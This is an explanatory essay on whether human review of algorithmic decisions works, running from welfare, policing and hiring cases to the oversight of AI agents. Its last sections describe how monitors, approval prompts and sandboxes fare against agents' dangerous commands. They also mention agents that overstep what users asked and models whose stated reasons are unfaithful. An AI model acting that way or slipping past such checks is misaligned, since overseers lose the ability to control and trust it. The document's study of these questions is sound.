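Most experiments last hours or weeks, so they treat a reviewer's skill as fixed, but the panels worried that it would decline. A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in August 2025, suggests they had reason to worry. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres then used the AI in randomly chosen examinations, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers later compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

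Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The true drop probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, but found that even highly skilled ones could be affected.

The comparison over time is the weak point. Chance determined who had an examination without AI after 2021, but not whether a patient came before or after that date, and other things may have changed at the centres in between. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention when the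 AI was off because they had got used to its help. The effect on patients that day would be the same, but inattention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

If the decline is real, it matters for oversight as well as for power cuts, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will also notice fewer that the AI misses. In the formula, *c* falls, and *e* falls too as the system improves, so review loses value for both reasons. A hospital could ask doctors to do some examinations without AI to keep in practice. But if the AI does find more adenomas, the patients in those examinations would be more likely to have one missed. The Australian jurors' demand that patients be able to accept or refuse AI might then have to include a right to refuse an examination without it.

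### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experiments on how people respond to errors have to include many of them. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Credit and benefits systems may be wrong far less often, so staying alert is likely to be harder in an office than in a laboratory. But a professional who has worked with one system for years may know its typical errors much better than any participant could.

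Many experiments also remove the reviewer's main advantage, which is access to information the system lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their professionals the same facts about applicants as the systems had. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded cases like the loan applicant's hospital stay. The professionals themselves thought their value lay in judging a person's particular situation. Such experiments can show that people are poor at second-guessing how a system uses shared information, but they don't test whether people can supply information it lacks. The radiologists' gains from clinical history suggest that people can.

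The experiments also largely leave out workplace pressure. Participants have no supervisor counting closed files, no form to fill in after each override, and no colleague who was blamed for the last mistake. They also have little at stake, as the professionals in the Commission's experiment earned only about €4 to €6 on average. This could bias the results in either direction, because larger stakes might make people check more carefully or make it safer for them to agree with the machine.

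In an office, it is also often impossible to find out who was right. Nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, or whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The interviewed professionals complained that without this feedback they could not judge their own decisions or the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined 106 experiments, warn that the tasks and arrangements researchers choose to study may not resemble the way organisations use AI. The experiments were also not designed to measure whether applicants felt that anyone had listened to them, which was a large part of why several of the panels wanted a human involved.

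## What reviewers do in working institutions, and who is held responsible

Job centres, police forces and insurers have the caseloads, managers and paperwork that experiments leave out. Some have recorded how often staff override a system or how long staff spend on a case. In several large systems, staff accepted nearly every output. Elsewhere, staff often overrode the system, sometimes correcting its mistakes and sometimes adding new ones.

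### Three systems whose output nearly always stood

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The software used eight facts from existing records, such as age and time out of work, and 16 more that a counsellor supplied after an interview. About a third of people were given the third profile, and most offices had little to offer them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government intended the result as advice and gave staff the final say.

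Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. Counsellors had to type a justification for changing a profile but not for accepting one, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. There were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

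Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. After interviewing the woman and looking at other evidence, an officer answers 35 questions, and the software returns one of five risk levels. The level determines how much protection she gets, from follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers could raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, produced the audit without access to the system's code or data.

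Officers leave the risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases. Eticas traces this figure to a 2014 study, and officials gave the same figure to the New York Times a decade later, for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Raising a level also uses up patrols that another woman may need. The system's designers set the cut-offs between levels partly to match the resources available for protection.

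The newspaper found risk levels for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. The software had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk, the levels that bring the least protection. Those two levels made up a larger share of all active cases, 87% to 94% between 2015 and 2021, so the ratings give some indication of who is in danger. The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings took place over a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner, and it credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks.

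At the American insurer Cigna, a company doctor had to sign any refusal made on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how this worked, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Software checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a doctor could refuse payment without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

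Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine claims, and that nobody went without care because the check came after treatment. But a patient who has already had the test still gets the bill, and a doctor's signature gives her reason to think a doctor considered her case.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

The time per case is the stronger evidence against Cigna. Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the reviewers could not have done a real review, however good the software was. A longer time would not prove that a real review took place.

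A low override rate proves much less because, as the calculation with the job applicants showed, a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also accept nearly everything. The Polish and Spanish cases add reasons that are more practical.

Polish counsellors did much of their judging before the software produced a profile. They had to fit an unemployed person's answers into fixed options, and the 22 options for why finding work was hard did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people employers rejected for having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score would otherwise have been. A counsellor who steers the answers has no need to override the result, so the records don't capture the counsellor's disagreement with the software.

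The percentage of cases changed is also a poor measure of how many staff are willing to disagree. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, but 49.3% of them had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because, with 234 people per counsellor, 0.58% is between one and two changes each on average. Eticas confuses cases with staff in one passage, where it writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score. The 95% is the share of scores left unaltered, and an officer who accepts that many may be paying close attention to the rest.

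In Spain, the acceptance rate includes cases in which the officer thought the risk level too high but could not reduce it, and cases in which nobody had gathered the facts that would have justified raising it. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of broken furniture. She was tired and wanted to go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the newspaper that the police never interviewed them. The software rated her risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. An officer who questioned the score that night would have needed more information, and time to get it, to know that the score was wrong.

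None of this shows that staff reviewed cases well. Hidden judgement can be arbitrary, and unemployed Poles could neither see which answers the counsellor had ticked nor appeal against their profile. The figures can't separate deference to a machine from lack of time, lack of information or fear of a supervisor. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's mental limitations. It finds that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology also determine whether staff can oversee an algorithm. An agency that blames automation bias for a low override rate may train its staff when they need smaller caseloads.

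### Staff who departed from the score

Since 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so some families were scored too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. They could identify the wrong scores by recalculating them, but the screeners didn't know which scores were wrong.

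Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's history, which they could look up themselves. But they did not catch every mistake, and a fault that makes a score conflict with the file may be easier to notice than an ordinary prediction error.

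Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions at the same office. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they considered the particular allegation and made allowances for information the algorithm didn't have. A narrower gap does not by itself mean that the right families were investigated, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear.

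Allegheny County and Poland both required staff to justify an override, so that rule alone cannot explain why Polish counsellors overrode the software so rarely. Allegheny's screeners had a separate source of information in the call itself, while the Polish counsellors relied mainly on a short interview whose answers they had just typed into the software.

American judges have even more freedom to depart from a score, and the results have been worse. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that they did so more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap.

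Reviewers can also depart from a score because they have a different aim. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who saw risk scores at sentencing were still lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a judge who does so is applying a principle that the score was never meant to include. The leniency would be a mistake if the only aim were to predict crime, and it helps to explain why the scores did not clearly reduce reoffending.

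Averages hide large differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of judges in one American court system made worse bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant facts it lacked and reacted less to striking events. A court could in principle restrict overrides to the judges who are good at them, but this would be hard to defend in public because a defendant's chance of a human decision would depend on the judge's statistics. Most institutions have also never collected those statistics.

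### British recruiters in 2026

The most recent field evidence concerns recruiters and comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). More than 30 employers described how they use automated tools between March 2025 and January 2026. They took part voluntarily, and the exercise was not an audit. If anything, volunteers are likely to be more confident about their practices than other firms.

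These employers mostly use the tools early, before anyone speaks to a candidate. Software scores written applications, personality tests, games and transcripts of video interviews. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places on its graduate and apprentice schemes. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each, reading them all would take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The company bought the software to avoid that reading, but meaningful review would require it.

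Most of the employers regarded their tools as decision support. Hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions. The regulator often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers.

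In the ICO's case study, software marks job candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO's view is that a green candidate in such a process may get a human decision while a red candidate gets an automated one, even though the same manager handles both.

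An override rate for the whole process would hide this. Suppose the manager changes the outcome for a fifth of the 1,000 people rated green and none of the 9,000 rated red. The overall rate would be 2%, which looks low but not negligible, yet every change would affect someone the software had rated favorably. To find out whether its review is real, an employer would have to calculate the rate separately for the people rated red.

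Employers' own accounts are more favourable. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 67% of organisations that had adopted AI reported significant checking of its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. That survey covered many uses besides hiring, so it does not strictly contradict the earlier finding. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

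The regulator did not measure how many good candidates the tools rejected. Many employers had not fully assessed the fairness of their process, and only a few regularly checked the outcomes for bias. So the findings are good evidence that the people who most need human involvement get the least, but do not show whether those people would have done better with a human.

### Who answered for the Dutch and Australian failures

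The panels wanted a human involved above all so that somebody could be held accountable. Two welfare scandals allow a rough comparison, because the Dutch authorities kept a human reviewer and the Australian government largely removed human checks.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk of error or fraud. Having a nationality other than Dutch could raise the score. An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official was not told why the system had flagged an application. The official therefore could not tell whether the applicant's nationality had raised the score.

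Better reviewers would have prevented only part of the harm. The authority also investigated whole groups of families on suspicion of fraud, and it interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could force parents to repay a year's benefit or more. The country's highest administrative court supported that interpretation until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents faced demands they often could not pay, and some lost their homes.

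A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed these families. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one too. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and in 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. Taxpayers bore nearly all of the cost, since the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another. The tax authority stopped using the model, and the data protection authority later began coordinating the supervision of algorithms.

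Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had declared each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so it looks as if she concealed earnings and owes money.

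Officials had previously looked into such discrepancies, often by contacting employers. From 2016 the scheme sent letters automatically and left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

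The government repaid the money, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and blamed ministers and senior officials, some of whom had known of legal advice against averaging. A later investigation found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached their code of conduct. Those who had already left could no longer be demoted or fined.

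### Whether a named reviewer made accountability easier

Green and Elish both warn that the person nearest the system will be blamed for its failures. In the Dutch and Australian scandals, the authorities first blamed the claimants, whom they treated as cheats. Ministers and senior officials, rather than ordinary staff, were blamed later, after years of work by parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. The reviewer in the Dutch process did not speed this up, and Australia's royal commission was able to establish who had known what even though the Australian process had no reviewer.

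In both countries, staff had noticed the problem. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. She eventually became the junior minister responsible for that compensation. The Australian compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned her superiors that the scheme was creating false debts. Both women had the competence and good intentions that reformers look for in an overseer, but neither had the power to stop what was happening. Their warnings later helped inquiries show that those in charge could have acted sooner.

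In Spain it is harder to say who decides. Eticas considers it unclear whether the officer or the VioGén system is responsible for a woman's risk level. One expert quoted by The Star thinks the algorithm relieves the police of some responsibility, while another expects people to credit the system when it succeeds and blame a human when it fails. The case of Stefany González Escarraman shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when several people are involved. In 2016 VioGén rated her risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. The next day she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge could have corrected the police's assessment but refused the order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

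Two public officials had dealt with her case, and the second treated the output of the first one's software as evidence. In 2020, four years too late to protect her, her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her. Holding the state liable was probably fairer than singling out one officer, and the family did not have to prove whose mistake it was. Spain has since revised the system. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) brought in a new protocol from 30 June 2025, with closer supervision of some cases. The new version also drops the lowest risk level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for another review because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low risk (Comunidad de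 Madrid, 2026), but four deaths are too few to judge the new version by.

At Cigna, a doctor's signature on a refusal probably made accountability harder. It identified a doctor, but a doctor who has not opened the file cannot explain the refusal. Patients had no reason to suspect that the file had gone unopened until reporters obtained the company's internal figures. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action to continue against Cigna, and the doctors who signed are not defendants.

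Poland's record-keeping made counsellors answerable to the wrong people. They had to explain to the ministry why they disagreed with the software, but did not have to explain agreeing with it to anyone, including the unemployed person. The pressure that ended the system came from outside the job centres, and the counsellors' final say played no part. A digital rights group, Panoptykon, went to court to obtain the scoring rules, the state audit office criticised the system as ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

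A reviewer can make accountability easier by writing down reasons that the affected person can read and challenge. If nobody has time to do that, it may be more honest for an organisation to admit that a system makes the decision. The ICO lets British employers either involve a person properly in every candidate's case or treat the decision as automated and provide the legal safeguards. Under the second option, a rejected candidate loses the individual attention that the citizens' panels wanted, but she can hold the company responsible without first finding out what a manager did in a few seconds. Many of the employers already had procedures for contesting a rejection, but most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too vague for candidates to know that software might have rejected them.

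## Can people oversee general-purpose systems and AI agents?

Each program in those job centres and police stations performed one task, such as rating the risk to one woman, and a person then made one decision about the result. Most of the laws and experiments described so far assume the same arrangement of one system, one output and one decision. This arrangement makes review easier because researchers can measure how often the output is wrong.

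General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any task a person can describe in words. Its output may be a ten-page analysis with no single right answer to check it against. An AI agent also acts on its own, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages.

### When checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use policing to argue that relying on human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent for many tasks. With a narrow tool, they say, the person and the machine do different jobs. The tool returns a risk score with a known error rate. The officer does not have to check the calculation, only to decide whether the score makes sense given everything else they know.

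A system that summarises a case file does the analyst's job of reading the material, choosing what matters and drawing conclusions. To find a mistake, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the system wasn't needed, or work it out, which repeats the work the system was meant to save. A police force therefore can't review the output fully and still save all of that work. Asking the system for its reasons doesn't solve this. Relins and Birks cite research in which models' stated reasons often did not reflect what had determined their answers.

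Suppose a detective takes over a case with 300 pages of evidence, and a system summarizes it in 40 statements, each with a page reference. At two minutes a page, reading the file takes ten hours, while checking the 40 references takes 80 minutes. But checking the references only reveals false statements. If the summary omits a witness who saw the suspect in another town, the detective has to read the whole file to find her. The argument is therefore stronger for omissions than for false statements.

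Checking only some of the statements saves more time but proves less. If one of 20 statements is false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 50% chance of missing it. If one of 100 is false, the chance is 90%, and if ten of 100 are false, the chance of missing all ten is 33%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. For a fixed amount of checking, finding no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy when the document is long, and errors are especially easy to miss when they are rare.

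### What happened with police reports

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns the audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer must correct and complete. This should be an easier test than the case file, because the officer was at the scene and can check the draft against memory. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said a report took 8 minutes on average with the tool and 23 without, according to KQED. Axon also advertised a time saving of 82%, but in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* a criminologist distrusted that figure because it came from officers' own estimates.

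*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 officers in one police department, in which the AI drafting tool did not make report writing faster. According to the digital rights group EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, found that the time they spent reviewing drafts cut into the time saved, and they had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that a different tool, which drafted witness statements from interviews with victims of domestic abuse in Hertfordshire, England, sometimes invented details. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation.

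The checking also seems to have missed some mistakes. In a later experiment that the ACLU describes, 92 senior officers rated 80 finished reports without knowing that Draft One had helped to write 20 of them. They rated those 20 lower for accuracy, enough to move an average report to about the 36th percentile, but approved them at the same rate as the others.

These results are consistent with the policing argument but do not prove it. Nobody counted how many of the drafts' errors the officers caught, and the raters had not witnessed the events, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed. The tools were also early versions, and newer models may need fewer corrections. Fort Collins may have saved 15 minutes a report, but its figures do not measure how carefully officers read the drafts. Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where they can, and to stop using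 general-purpose AI in operations until someone has tested it for the particular tasks.

### Where checking is cheaper than producing

The policing argument fails for tasks in which an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Drawing up a timetable for 300 exams can take days, but a simple program can confirm in a second that no student has two exams at once. In mathematics, software can check every step of a formal proof, however the proof was found. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes the same approach for law, letting a system guess at arguments as long as a checker with fixed rules rejects all the invalid ones. Someone would first have to translate the law and the facts into a formal language, which is plausible for a tax threshold but much less so for whether a witness is telling the truth.

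*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and by how far a machine can check the result:

| | A machine can check the result | A person has to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | Fixing a simple software bug: an agent can work alone | Writing a standard report: a person must review it |
| New task | Designing an algorithm that has to pass set tests: an agent can correct many of its own mistakes | Research or business strategy: a person must both set the goal and check the result |

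Police reports and case summaries belong in the right-hand column, as do most of the decisions that worried the citizens' panels. Even for tasks in the left-hand column, a check covers only what somebody thought to specify. Relins and Birks cite tests in which AI-written programs passed their automatic checks but were often still unfit for use.

Better AI will not necessarily reduce the work of human checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a more capable model can produce many more documents at little extra cost, but each one still needs its own check. A reviewer who could once read everything may then have time to read only a sample.

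### From one output to hundreds of actions

Suppose a benefits agency asks an AI agent to merge two databases of claimants, a job that would take a skilled programmer a day. The agent takes 400 actions, such as opening files, running commands and changing records. Even if each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 400 is. A programmer who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need three hours and 20 minutes, nearly half the working day that the agent was supposed to save.

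Reviewing only the finished database would be quicker, but the database could look perfect even if the agent had copied claimants' medical details to a public website along the way. The programmer also has to remember earlier steps to judge a single action. For example, whether deleting a file is harmless or disastrous depends on whether the agent made a copy 50 steps earlier.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also makes people worse at it by depriving them of practice, as the citizens' panels feared. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are for the rare emergency that needs them. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason to keep clicking "approve". Developers may then treat those approvals as a sign of good work and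 train the next version on them. This could produce agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve, even if nobody intended it.

There is still little evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on older research into automation, studies of other uses of AI and developers' accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. They expect better displays and logs to help, but not to eliminate the fatigue of a long session. Many of their remedies match the reformers', but they would also separate the roles of overseer and user.

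### How often people approve, and what they catch

Most of the published data come from programmers, who took up agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop. That interpretation is reasonable, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

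People who do receive requests nearly always agree to them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with override rates, this proves little by itself, because most of the actions are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative. A person can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command is often hard to interpret without the other commands.

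Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that assesses each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

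The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also benefits from the conclusion that its agent needs fewer interruptions. Even so, low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop to 5%, because the stakes were the same at the start of the session.

People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Staying alert is easier in this setting than during hours of coding, because the requests were few and in plain language,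 and more than a third were unwanted.

Surveys suggest that programmers know they are not reading everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not, perhaps because heavier users both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

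### What could replace approval of every step

If the programmer approved all 400 actions, that would satisfy the wording of the Belgian panel's demand for human involvement throughout a process, but the experiments suggest that the programmer would catch very little by the last hundred. Developers and researchers offer four alternatives, which an organisation can combine.

Asking for approval only before consequential or irreversible steps comes closest to the panel's idea. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by its business customers' agents are irreversible, which would be about three of the 400. A programmer could properly examine three actions, as well as the plan at the start. But fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participants.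 The participants blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, no better than people who had decided on every action.

It is also hard to tell in advance which steps will matter. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident report summary, which seems a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child or vulnerable adult needs protection. Under this approach, a human makes the decision at the steps somebody has marked as important and has no involvement in the others.

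Limits on an agent's actions work even when nobody is paying attention. The benefits agency could give its agent a copy of the databases and no internet connection, so that the agent could not destroy the originals or publish them. People still decide the purpose and boundaries of the work, as a human over the loop does, but they no longer judge individual actions. An agent that is allowed to edit claimants' records can still edit them wrongly. People are also reluctant to set firm limits. When Yan let participants make rules in advance, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

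Automated checks reduce human involvement the most. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system OpenAI uses for its own coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within set limits and needed no approval. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and the other three reached a person. Anthropic made a similar check the default for many of its users in August 2026.

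If the aim is to prevent damage, the case for such checks is strong. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The other 110 dangerous commands would have got past both. The programmer Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but stresses the 11% it misses, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The panels also wanted more than fewer errors, and an automated check provides little of the rest, because no person has considered the action or can explain why they allowed it.

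A later audit can restore some of that, because an auditor has time to reconstruct what happened, explain it to the people affected and establish who set the limits. But an audit requires good records, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions. EFF likewise found no record of which parts of police reports written with Draft One came from the AI and which from the officer, so an auditor cannot tell whether the officer corrected the draft or merely signed it.

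An audit comes too late for anyone to intervene, later even than the "last word" that the Belgian panel considered too small a role for humans. How much this matters depends on the action. If the agent deletes a claimant's record, the agency can restore it from a copy, but if it sends her medical details to the wrong address, the agency can only use the audit to explain to her how it happened.
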